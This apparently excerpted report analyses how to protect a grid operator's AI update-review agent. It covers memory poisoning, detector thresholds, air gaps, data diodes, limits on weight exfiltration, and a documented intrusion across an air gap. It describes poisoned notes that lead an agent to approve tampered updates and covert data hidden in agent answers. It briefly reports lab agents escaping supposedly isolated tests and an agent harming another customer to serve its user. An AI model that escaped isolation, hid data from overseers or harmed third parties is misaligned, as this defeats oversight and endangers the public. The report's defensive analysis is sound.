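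However, accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage. The check at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions. Bhowmik had 50 of the withheld memories examined, and only two contained any reason for distrust. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those 26 cases the agent answered correctly without the defence but incorrectly with it. The model judged each memory without seeing the question or the original conversation, which may be why it rejected so many harmless ones. If the grid agent lost a true warning about a driver in this way, it might approve an update it should have held.

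The test was also limited to one small model, and its source check could never block anything because the conversations carried no information about origin. At the grid operator, the 0.4 per cent rate would mean about 2,900 blocked entries a year, but the number could be higher because software reviews may contain far more suspicious-looking text than ordinary conversation.

Technical notes cause trouble for some filters. Gao and colleagues tried one that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It cut the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks from 94.4 to 61.3 per cent, while attacks still succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time. The grid agent's notes are full of web addresses, computer names and configuration values, which such a filter treats as improbable, while it treats a well-written false note as normal.

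Accuracy stayed at 93.8 per cent with the combined defence in the same benchmark. But two of its three parts let the original harmless memories in without checking them, so this figure doesn't measure how those parts treat legitimate new information. The researchers set adjustable thresholds, aiming to keep 85 per cent of harmless memories. If the grid agent lost the other 15 per cent, it would lose about 110,000 true notes a year.

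A low attack success rate can be misleading unless usefulness is also measured. In a separate test, the researchers rejected every new entry, and attacks succeeded only 3.7 per cent of the time, less often than against any real defence they tried. But the agents then got just 2.2 per cent of tasks right when the answer depended on a legitimate update.

*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) examined at which stage of the memory process an operator can reduce risk with the least loss of usefulness. Across 11 models and two benchmarks, usefulness and risk rose and fell together when the researchers changed how much memory the agents retrieved. Some policies for managing stored memories could break that link. An operator may therefore gain more from managing stored memories better than from having the agent retrieve fewer of them.

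Tracing the influence of individual memories takes far more computing. Gao and colleagues ran their whole benchmark on local models, with every defence, in about three days on four processors. The analysis that removed memories and reran the tasks took about eleven days. An operator could run this analysis for a few disputed approvals, but probably not for every review.

### Several signals and a narrow task

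Defenders can use several detectors. An attacker who has to pass several independent checks needs more knowledge and preparation, and an agent with a narrow job gives the attacker fewer ways to hide. The arithmetic supports using several detectors, but the result depends on how the operator combines their alarms. The table assumes that each detector catches 95 per cent of hostile entries, wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the other detectors.

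| When the operator raises an alarm | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Detectors the attacker must evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the entry | 7,300 | 0.065% | 1 |
| Either of two flags it | 14,500 | 0.034% | 2 |
| Both of two flag it | 73 | 5.8% | 1 |
| At least two of three flag it | 218 | 2.2% | 2 |
| All three flag it | 0.7 | 85% | 1 |

Raising an alarm only when all three detectors flag a problem nearly eliminates false alarms, but the attacker then has to evade only one detector. Raising an alarm when any detector flags a problem makes evasion harder but doubles the false alarms. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves about four false alarms a week and still forces the attacker to evade two detectors.

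Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes. In Bhowmik's test, the model judging each turn blocked the same three harmless turns in every run, so running the same detector again adds no information. A change of model or policy can also set off several detectors at once. If the second of two detectors also flagged a fifth of the harmless entries that the first had flagged, the 73 false alarms in the table would become about 1,460.

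The best evidence for combining defences comes from Gao and colleagues, who used three together and cut the overall attack success rate to 10.7 per cent, about half the rate with the best single defence. Their results also allow a rough test of whether the three defences fail independently. If they did, their separate results would predict success rates of about 4 per cent for direct attacks and 18 per cent for dormant ones. The measured rates were 3.9 and 14.2 per cent, so the combination did at least as well as predicted. For fragmented attacks, the measured rate was 11.6 per cent, compared with a prediction of about 3 per cent, because the fragments that got past one defence tended to get past the others too.

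Fragmented attacks take more work to prepare. Many of the benchmark's first drafts failed because their pieces didn't combine to produce the intended effect, and people had to rewrite them. In tests with three models, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* found that existing legitimate memories greatly reduced the success of attacks, although Wang and colleagues' attack still works in a full memory store.

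Rehearsal also takes more work. If an entry must get past three independent detectors that each stop 95 per cent of drafts, the attacker needs about 18,400 drafts for a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with 45 for one detector. A language model could easily write that many. Getting accurate copies of all three detectors, along with the operator's thresholds and existing notes, would be harder. Stealing those takes a separate break-in, which gives the defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

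The case for a narrow task is based more on reasoning than on tests. The office email that set off Leong's detector would be unusual for the grid agent, which has no reason to write to strangers. The operator could also check only the entries that draw on outside text and can affect an approval. If these made up 2 per cent of all entries and included the 5 hostile ones, a single detector would raise 146 false alarms a year, and about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real. If two independent detectors had to agree before raising an alarm, about 76 per cent of alarms would be real.

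A narrow task also makes it practical to check facts outside memory. *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora and Menon, trained an attacker that learned to plant convincing memories and get them retrieved. The target agent often saw the false memory and still answered correctly, because it could look up the true value with an authoritative tool. This is limited evidence, but the method suits the grid agent. Engineers could list the addresses each installer may contact in a system that the agent can read but not change. In June, the agent would find that the licence server wasn't on the list and hold the update, regardless of its notes. The attacker would then have to get the address onto the list by deceiving an engineer or breaking into the system that stores it.

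## Why is an air gap proposed for critical AI operations?

Lists of approved addresses and tampering detectors both depend on computers, and a state that can reach a computer over a network can probably break into it eventually. It could then change the list, or copy the detector or switch it off, and these defenses would no longer help. Supporters of air gaps therefore want to remove the network route for the few operations where one successful attack would be disastrous.

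In its study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, partly because of unknown software flaws. OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet connections, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and RAND warns that capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them.

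Every program that an outsider can reach adds to the risk. If the attacker has an unknown flaw in any given program with probability *p*, and the flaws are independent, the chance that he can get into at least one of *n* programs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose *p* is 2 per cent. With 50 reachable programs, the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of exploiting at least one. If an air gap leaves only the five programs that open files brought in by staff, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Some risk remains because a malicious file can exploit the program that opens it.

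### What disconnection blocks

With no outside connection, an outsider can't scan the grid agent's host for flaws or log in from abroad. A stolen password is useless to anyone who can't reach a keyboard inside the building. Outsiders also find it harder to poison a shared agent by asking it questions, but a contractor on site can still ask them. An attacker can also recruit an employee, tamper with a server before delivery, or hide malicious code on a drive that staff will carry in. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack an AI developer includes digital access to air-gapped networks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both sophisticated insiders and states as threats to AI data centres.

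The gap also has to be real. In 2026, agents at AI laboratories reached outside systems from tests that staff had thought were isolated.

An intruder on a connected network usually looks around, sends a command, reads the result and then decides what to do next. On an isolated host, malicious code can't contact him for instructions, so he has to plan everything in advance. He can't correct a mistake or call off the operation, and he may never learn whether it worked. This seriously hinders a break-in but hinders memory poisoning less, since the MemGhost attack needed only one email and no feedback.

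An air gap also stops bulk theft over the network. A limit on outgoing data can do part of this job on a connected system, and RAND gives the example of a server that may send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. The protection depends on the size of what the attacker wants:

| Target | Size | Time to steal at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 120-billion-parameter model | 240 gigabytes | 68 years |
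| A year of the grid agent's notes, at 500 bytes each | 365 megabytes | 38 days |
| A list of substations that run software with known flaws | 10 kilobytes | 90 seconds |

The limit works well for weights but poorly for the short list that a saboteur would find most useful. An air gap stops even that list from leaving over the network. Somebody could still carry it out, or send it through a covert channel, which uses something not meant for communication, such as sound or radio emissions. The channel would need very little capacity because the list is short.

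Finally, an isolated agent can't browse the live web, where an attacker can change a page minutes before the agent reads it, or show the agent one version and human visitors another. If staff import documents as files, they can inspect exactly what the agent will read and keep a copy for investigators, although they will still import false statements that look harmless.

### Sabotage that needs no return path

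The supplier's sentence about a licence server is one of these. The agent needs information about the controller software, so in March staff bring in the release notes. Somebody may read them first, but the remark about the licence server looks harmless, and the agent stores it. In June, staff bring in the tampered update. The installer tries to contact the licence server from the isolated test machine and fails. The agent retrieves the remark, treats the attempt as normal, and approves the update.

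Because the operator isolated only the reviewer, the attacker can still send code to the substation computers if they are connected to the internet. If the substations are isolated too, the licence server can't reach them and this version of the attack fails.

An attacker who expected isolation would leave out the licence server and put the harmful instructions in the update itself, set to act on a chosen date. The attack would then work without a return path. He would still need a way in, which the operator has to provide for every update, and approval from the agent, whose job is to approve updates. He would also have to know the substation equipment well enough to write code that worked the first time. Most criminals could not do this, but RAND's top class of attacker probably could.

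The same weakness affects designs that let data travel only inwards. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose an AI terminal that receives data by broadcast or through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data one way. They call the terminal air-gapped because it has no return path to any outside network. They argue formally that this reduces the threats to the terminal, but the argument rests on their own definition of the attacker. They have also applied for a patent on the design. At the grid operator, such a terminal would help keep records secret, but it would let in the false release notes and the tampered update.

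### Who proposes isolation, and for what

The SL5 system that RAND outlined in 2024 keeps model weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND made that exception because customers expect to reach models online. It concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable. For a lower security level, it also suggested isolated rooms where engineers can run any code they need on the weights. No storage device may enter or leave these rooms.

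The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much the strictest measures would achieve. Some thought the measures for Security Level 3, which don't require complete isolation, were enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The case for isolation at the strictest level depends on contested judgement as well as evidence.

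The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that AI laboratories on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The group, whose members wrote the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants American laboratories to be able to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo also wants SL5 to be available without being imposed on every system. He proposes small pilot facilities that would run trained models and could take in a model if its makers discovered after training that it was critical to protect.

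RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is closer to what a grid operator might need. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, designed to prevent tampering as well as theft, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND now thinks they can be built with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 view, but it applies to a narrower purpose. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes first, and acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use.

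In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, recommend air-gapped language models for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Their main worry is that cloud providers can see everything their customers ask, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also want organisations to keep control of their data and comply with laws on where it may be stored. The Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the paper.

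Much of this is an argument for running a model on one's own servers, which would keep questions away from a cloud provider even without an air gap. Viggh and Tsagaratos also mention prompt injection, which isolation does less to prevent. Hostile text can mislead a model wherever it runs, and an air gap only reduces the number of ways the text can reach it.

### Restricting the agent instead

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends isolating agents by segmentation rather than an air gap, with high-risk agents in separate domains and no agent able to write to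 the logs.

The agencies recognise that attackers can get in through an agent's memory. They advise operators to monitor how an agent uses its memory, along with its prompts, tool calls and decisions, but do not explain how to recognise a poisoned memory entry.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the grid example. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time, and the agent does both. An air gap wouldn't have prevented this, because the insider already had access. Narrower permissions would have prevented it, as would the agencies' rule that a person must review any request to delete logs.

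Taken literally, the agencies' advice means that the grid agent shouldn't approve substation updates on any network. It could still compare versions and run tests, while an engineer made the decision. This would cost far less than an isolated facility. But the engineer would rely on the agent's report, and a poisoned note could make a dangerous connection look routine in that report too. The agencies also acknowledge that critical infrastructure already uses agents, and for high-stakes actions they recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval.

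### Staying connected with protected hardware

Supporters of confidential computing would keep the network connection and use hardware to shield the model and its data from the host computer. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says this allows cloud services in which no party has to trust another with confidential information. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists examples of similar services that Apple, Meta and Google already offer.

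A connected system would give the grid operator's agent current information about flaws and attacks. It would also give the operator a wider choice of models, since leading developers often protect their weights by offering models only through the cloud. NVIDIA proposes a compromise in which a model runs on the customer's premises while its developer keeps control of the weights. The customer decides what data goes in, where the results go and what the system may log.

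Confidential computing can restrain a dishonest administrator who controls the host, whereas an air gap doesn't stop someone already inside. But Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from protected hardware with cheap equipment, and NVIDIA warns that the technology doesn't protect against flaws in the application. It also wouldn't protect against a poisoned memory.

An operator can combine confidential computing with an air gap. RAND's benchmarks introduce confidential computing at Security Level 4 and complete network isolation at Security Level 5. The experts, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting model weights, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024.

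### Choosing what to isolate

Few people propose isolating every AI system. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* quotes Guo and Tomlinson, who call for encryption, access control, monitoring and "sometimes physical air-gapping". An operator can decide when to use an air gap by asking how much harm a subverted operation could do, whether anyone could undo that harm in time, and how much live information the operation needs from outside.

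The Five Eyes agencies use a similar test based on impact, likelihood and reversibility. The likelihood of a state attack is hard to estimate because so few become public. The need for live data is easier to judge, and it determines whether an isolated system could do the job.

An operator that considers only its own losses will underestimate the harm. Nevo points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A grid operator's estimate should include the homes and hospitals that would lose power.

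Whether a harm can be undone is separate from how large it is. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The harm was small, but the agent couldn't undo it. After a substation update, engineers may be able to restore the old software in an hour, but they can't undo the effects of a blackout.

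Four of the grid operator's tasks give different answers:

| Task | Harm if subverted | Can staff undo it? | Need for live outside data | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving routine substation updates | Harmful code on equipment that supplies power | The software change, but not a blackout | Low, as most updates can wait a day | Isolate the agent and have an engineer authorise the result |
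| Collecting news of software flaws | A missed warning or a false report | Usually, if nobody has acted on it | High | Keep the agent connected, with no power to approve anything |
| Drafting maintenance schedules | Delays and wasted visits | Yes, before work begins | Moderate | Use a segmented network and ordinary checks |
| Approving an emergency fix during an attack | Harmful code, or continued exposure if the fix is late | Often not in time | High | Leave the decision to engineers, with a connected agent gathering information |

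Routine approvals are the best candidates for an air gap because the possible harm is severe and a short delay usually matters little. Emergency fixes could do just as much harm, but an air-gapped reviewer working from yesterday's information might make the wrong decision.

The operator would therefore need at least two agents, one connected and one isolated, and would have to keep their memories separate. Suppose the connected agent summarises the supplier's website and staff carry the summary to the isolated agent. The isolated agent would then receive the false claim in the words of the operator's own agent, which might make it look more trustworthy than it did on the website. Staff should import the supplier's original files instead, labelled as outside material. The isolated agent should also start with an empty memory or one that engineers have checked, because disconnecting an agent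 doesn't remove false notes it has already stored.

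## How would an air-gapped AI facility work?

An air-gapped grid agent would still need to receive updates and documents, return its verdicts, and run on software that somebody maintains. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a detailed account of how a facility could meet these needs. They wrote it for AI laboratories whose models may soon automate research, so it requires more than most utilities could justify. RAND's secure inference data centre has a narrower purpose and tighter restrictions.

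### One isolated network, several sites

In the SL5 draft, "air-gapped" means that the network has no external connection. The network may still join several data centres and offices, so the grid operator could keep its servers at one site and let engineers use the agent from a secure room at headquarters.

Cables between sites cross ground the operator doesn't control, and an attacker could tap them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require at least two encryption devices in series at each connection, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, a problem that an operator with only one site avoids.

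The isolated network contains smaller networks called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that works directly on their weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Staff use encrypted drives to move anything too large for the enclave's outbound data limit.

An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and has a valid signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. These rules would make research very slow, so experiments, including those that AI models write, run on restricted machines in the outer network. The grid operator could divide its work in the same way. It would keep the agent's model and memory in the enclave and put the supplier's update on a test machine outside, where a Rowhammer program couldn't reach the weights.

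The rule about signed code doesn't keep out the supplier's sentence about a licence server, though, because the signed agent program would store the sentence as ordinary text.

### Shielded rooms and two-person access

Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. Equipment smooths the power supply, because changes in power use can reveal what a computer is doing. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks holding enclave systems have their own shielding, and cables carrying enclave traffic out of the room run through hardened, alarmed conduit. US government rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues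 want it for encrypted traffic too.

Commercial buildings seldom have enough protection against stray signals. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data centre standards rarely recommend it, except for classified sites. An operator that rents ordinary server space would probably have to rebuild it or move.

People enter through two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following close behind. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present. They accompany everybody else, including the manufacturer's technicians, and log what the visitors do.

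Sensitive commands also need two people. One way to enforce this is to split a secret key *k* into two shares:

b = k ⊕ a

Here *a* is a random string of bits as long as the key, and ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If *k* is 1011 and *a* is 0110, then *b* is 1101. One person holds *a* and another holds *b*, and combining the two shares with ⊕ gives back 1011. A spy who steals one share learns nothing, because every possible key remains equally likely.

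A second person offers less protection against deception than against theft, because the same misleading report from the agent can convince both engineers.

### RAND's purpose-built facility

RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions, uses data diodes, and moves data between them through formally verified protocols. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its written specification. Small systems are easier to verify, so RAND wants purpose-built components with as few features as possible, designed from the overall concept down to the circuits.

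Such a proof could show that the transfer software never accepts a badly formed file or sends data to the wrong partition, but not that the contents of a well-formed file are true.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reach similar choices by starting from the losses an owner wants to prevent and removing every step and feature the job doesn't require. For an AI data centre that faces a state attacker, they chose intermittent service that tolerates delay, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control of everything that enters. They compare the result to a factory, and think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Their slides present the judgement of practitioners, including Comer, who works at RAND, and contain no test results.

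The two designs differ mainly in how much change they allow:

| | SL5 draft | RAND's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train, study and run models | Run trained models |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Main control on data transfer | Hardware limit on data leaving each enclave | Data diodes and verified protocols |
| People | Pairs of highly vetted staff | Restricted physical access |

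RAND's restrictions would hinder the grid operator less than they would a laboratory, which changes its code every day and would struggle with fixed software. The grid agent does the same job each day, and most of its reviews can wait.

### How a request enters and an answer leaves

A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing to transmit with, so even an attacker who controls all its software can't send data back along the fibre.

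Srinivasan and Vasu also count weaker arrangements as one-way links, including an ordinary network connection on which software disables outgoing traffic. An attacker who took control of that software could presumably turn outgoing traffic back on, so the grid operator should insist on a link that is made one-way by hardware.

In an ordinary file transfer, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats anything that was lost. A diode blocks the confirmations, so the sender has to transmit spare copies in advance. If a file has *N* packets, each copy of a packet has an independent chance *p* of getting lost, and the sender transmits *k* copies of each, then:

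chance that the whole file arrives = (1 − p^k)^N

If a sender splits a 500-megabyte update into 500,000 packets and one in 10,000 is lost, sending each packet once loses about 50 of them, and the transfer almost certainly fails. Sending each packet twice raises the chance of success to 99.5 per cent if losses are independent. Losses often come in bursts, so a real system would spread the copies out in time or use error-correcting codes, which need less extra data. The receiver then checks the file's hash. If the check fails, a person has to arrange another copy, because the receiver can't request one.

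A request and its answer each need their own diode. In the grid operator's case, an engineer places the update and a short request on a sending machine, which signs them. The inbound diode carries them to a receiving machine, which verifies the signature before it opens anything. Srinivasan and Vasu insist on this order because a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. The agent then reviews the update and fills in a form with its verdict and the update's hash. Another machine checks the form and sends it through the outbound diode. The engineers already have a copy of the update, so it never has to leave the facility. They compare their copy's hash with the one on the form to make sure they install the file the agent reviewed.

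The signature proves only who sent the file. Srinivasan and Vasu treat the sender as a trusted party, so anyone who steals the signing key or controls the sending machine can get a malicious file accepted.

Two diodes also form a loop. Malicious code inside the facility could hide data in the agent's answers, and the attacker could hide new commands in the next update. The loop is slow, and every message has to pass the format checks, but it can still carry communication in both directions. The form can limit how much data the answers hide. A choice between "approve" and "hold" carries one bit, and the engineers can recalculate the hash themselves, so neither leaves much room for hidden data, while a free-text explanation leaves far more.

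If the two diodes connect to the operator's office network, the facility is no longer strictly air-gapped. To keep a true air gap, the operator would connect both diodes to standalone machines instead, and staff would carry files to and from those machines.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Thiergart and colleagues use hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit still holds after an attacker has taken over the software, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes if only that much has left the data centre.

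The time needed to send out a stolen model is:

time = size / rate

A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second can carry it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Text needs far less capacity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 30,000 bytes a day, or an average of 2.8 bits per second.

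| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time if compressed 16 times | Time if compressed 100 times | Average text users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds | 360 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours | 360,000 |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 1.6 years | 93 days | 3,600 |
| 250 bit/s | 1,000 years | 63 years | 10 years | 90 |

The user numbers are based on the assumption that demand is even throughout the day. Real demand has peaks, so a service would need some spare capacity or its users would have to wait.

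The table has columns for compressed weights because a thief can shrink a model much further than its owner would. A company that serves customers needs its model to run quickly, whereas a thief can spend weeks restoring a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16 times with little loss of accuracy. Their evidence for compression of 100 times or more in larger models is weaker, because it rests largely on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Owners often store models in a compressed form already, which reduces how much further a thief can shrink them. Even so, an operator that wants a margin of safety should calculate the limit from the compressed size.

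Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and how long the defenders want a theft to take. Their method assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. To reduce the output, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a brief experiment plan for a less capable model in the outer network to carry out.

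*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter version of this arrangement. A less capable gateway model writes all the text that users see and sends questions to the most capable model, which may answer with only a limited number of bits. The limit could be very low because ordinary text compresses well and weights are generally harder to compress.

The grid agent could work within a limit of 250 bits per second. A 1,000-word report would take a little over three minutes to send, and 100 such reports would take just over five hours. But the short list of vulnerable substations would get out within minutes.

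If the operator uses a model that anyone can download, a thief has no reason to steal the weights. The limit on what leaves the facility would then protect little except the agent's memory and any training the operator had added, so controls on what enters deserve more of the budget.

### Bringing in a document, an update and a new model

In Thiergart and colleagues' design, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. A program there screens it for hostile content, such as hidden instructions or poisoned training data. Data that passes can enter the internal systems. Anything the program flags or can't process is quarantined until it is cleared or rejected. A person reviews either every quarantined item or a sample large enough to test the screening.

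The March release notes would pass screening because the sentence about the licence server contains no commands or suspicious code. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers, and they doubt that research will solve the problem in time.

They also want organisations to record which version of the screening program examined each file, so that staff can rescan old files when the program improves. If an improved version flags the release notes in May, deleting the file won't remove the claim from the agent's memory. The operator also needs a record linking each of the agent's notes to its source, so that engineers can find and remove everything the agent derived from that file before the June review.

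The tampered update arrives in June. Staff check the supplier's signature, which is valid because the attacker controls the supplier's release channel. Screening for known malicious code is unlikely to find code written for this one target. The update then goes to the test machine, where the agent can examine and run it.

Patches for the facility's own software go through more steps because they will run with far more privileges. Engineers test each patch on a copy of the system, a second person approves it, and the operator signs it for use in the enclave. If the facility followed RAND's design, with fixed software, even a small patch might require engineers to repeat some of the proofs, so they would probably collect several patches and install them together.

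A replacement model is much larger than a document or a patch. A 240-gigabyte model would cross a 1-gigabit inbound diode in about 32 minutes. The outbound limit doesn't apply to imports, but an encrypted drive may still be simpler. Two people would authorise the import and compare the hash of the weights with the value the developer signed.

The hash can't reveal hidden behaviour, so the operator could have the new model repeat several hundred old reviews, including some with tampered updates, and investigate every verdict that differs from the old model's. Engineers would also need to recalibrate any memory detector that relies on the model's judgement. They should keep the old weights inside the facility in case the new model does worse.

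### What isolation costs

F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* points out that most AI security tools rely on the internet to check licences, update their rules and receive news of threats. Without these updates, tools in an isolated system gradually lose the ability to recognise new attacks. F5 sells security products for such networks, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but a tool with an old list of attacks will clearly miss new ones.

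Patches also arrive late. If staff import files once a week, the average delay is three and a half days, and five days of testing would bring it to more than a week. The delay is less dangerous than on a connected system, because outsiders can't reach the flawed program directly. But an attacker who learns of the flaw from the published patch could exploit it with a malicious document in the next import.

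Staffing may be the largest regular expense. Keeping two people in a room at all hours takes 336 person-hours a week. If each person works 35 hours a week after leave and training, the operator needs ten people, who would cost $1.5 million a year at $150,000 each. A room that opens for only 40 hours a week needs three. The operator would have to put all of them through the strictest vetting and monitor them closely afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues are still examining whether such monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

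The intermittent service that Comer and Young recommend also leaves expensive chips idle between batches of work. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about when to stop a system for containment or repair.

Laboratories that train one model across several data centres face a further problem that the grid operator doesn't, because their sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each round of training produces. For a model of 500 billion parameters, one uncompressed exchange at two bytes per parameter is another terabyte, or 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers bandwidth limits as a way to enforce treaties, suggests that a delay of ten hours per exchange might be enough to deter distributed training. Training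 across sites may therefore be infeasible under the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could instead carry the gradients between sites on drives once a day.

### What remains unbuilt or unresolved

The SL5 draft is version 0.1, and no later version appears to have come out by early October 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other controls to future revisions. According to the agenda from NIST (2026), Thiergart presented it in July at a workshop on AI data centre security, alongside talks on a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Guo and Tomlinson published their NIST analysis the same month, also as a first public draft.

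An operator that wants better security sooner could start with a lower level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that organisations could introduce in six to twelve months. RAND designed them to protect model weights against organised crime and insiders, so they would be only a first step for an operator that expects a state attacker.

RAND's facility still needs detailed design work and prototypes. The SL5 draft depends on accelerators with security features that current products lack, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

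It is also unclear who should certify that a finished facility is secure enough. Under the draft, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager does this, but Thiergart and colleagues question whether that gives as much assurance as government accreditation. A private company may also be unable to vet its staff well enough, since it lacks a government's information and legal powers. Both problems are reasons for a grid operator to involve the government before construction starts, because walls and shielding that fail an inspection are expensive to replace.

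## How have attackers crossed air gaps?

In the best-documented cases, attackers reached isolated systems through something the owner had connected or let in, such as a server linked to the office network, a USB drive or an employee with a valid pass. Researchers have also shown that malicious code can send data out of an isolated computer through heat, sound or changes in electrical power. Most of these methods are slow, and all of them require the code to be on the computer already.

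### Operation Highland

On 8 June 2026 the security company Sygnia published its investigation of a break-in it named Operation Highland. A group linked to China, which Sygnia calls Velvet Ant, had been inside an unnamed organisation's network since at least 2016. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, a Czech account of the investigation, compares this with the median stay for espionage intruders, which the security firm Mandiant puts at 122 days, about one-thirtieth as long.

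The group wanted to reach a part of the network that ran critical infrastructure and had no direct internet connection. It began with the organisation's internet-facing servers. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* (2026) notes that Sygnia does not explain how the group got into them. On those servers the group installed an altered copy of a public networking tool, which connected out to a machine the group controlled and let the group run commands. Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* reports that the tool looked like part of the operating system in the list of running programs.

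Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes how the group then ran commands in the isolated part:

1. The attackers sent a web request to a public server running Nginx, a common web server program.
2. Altered settings on that server passed the request to a second server inside the organisation.
3. The second server, which also had altered settings, handed the request to a process that started a program called "uptime". A harmless Linux command has the same name.
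4. The false "uptime" read its instructions from the request, opened a remote login session to a server in the isolated part, and ran a script there.

The group collected sensitive data this way without a direct link between the isolated machines and the internet. To keep its access, it made three changes to how Linux machines check who is logging in. A password reset, the usual response to a stolen account, would not have undone any of them.

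| What the group changed | What this allowed | Why new passwords didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The module that checks passwords (PAM) | Logging in with a secret password and, in some versions, recording every user's name and password | The secret password still worked, and the module could record the new ones |
| The remote login programs (OpenSSH) | Recording passwords and every command typed | Staff typed their new passwords into the same programs |
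| The list of cryptographic keys a server accepts | Logging in without a password | The keys don't depend on passwords |

Sygnia found nine versions of the password module, each compiled in a separate environment, which suggests a well-funded group. The attackers could turn off the recording during their own sessions and gave their hidden files false dates. The altered programs worked normally for staff and produced no unusual log entries, so alert-based monitoring had nothing to detect.

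A comparison with known good copies would have revealed the altered programs, provided it ran on a separate machine that the intruders didn't control.

### Why removal was difficult

The Hacker News (2026) explains that defenders have to remove the altered login software before they reset any passwords, or the attackers will steal the new ones too. But administrators log in through the same software, so if they install the wrong package or leave out another program it needs, they can lock themselves out of a server that runs critical equipment.

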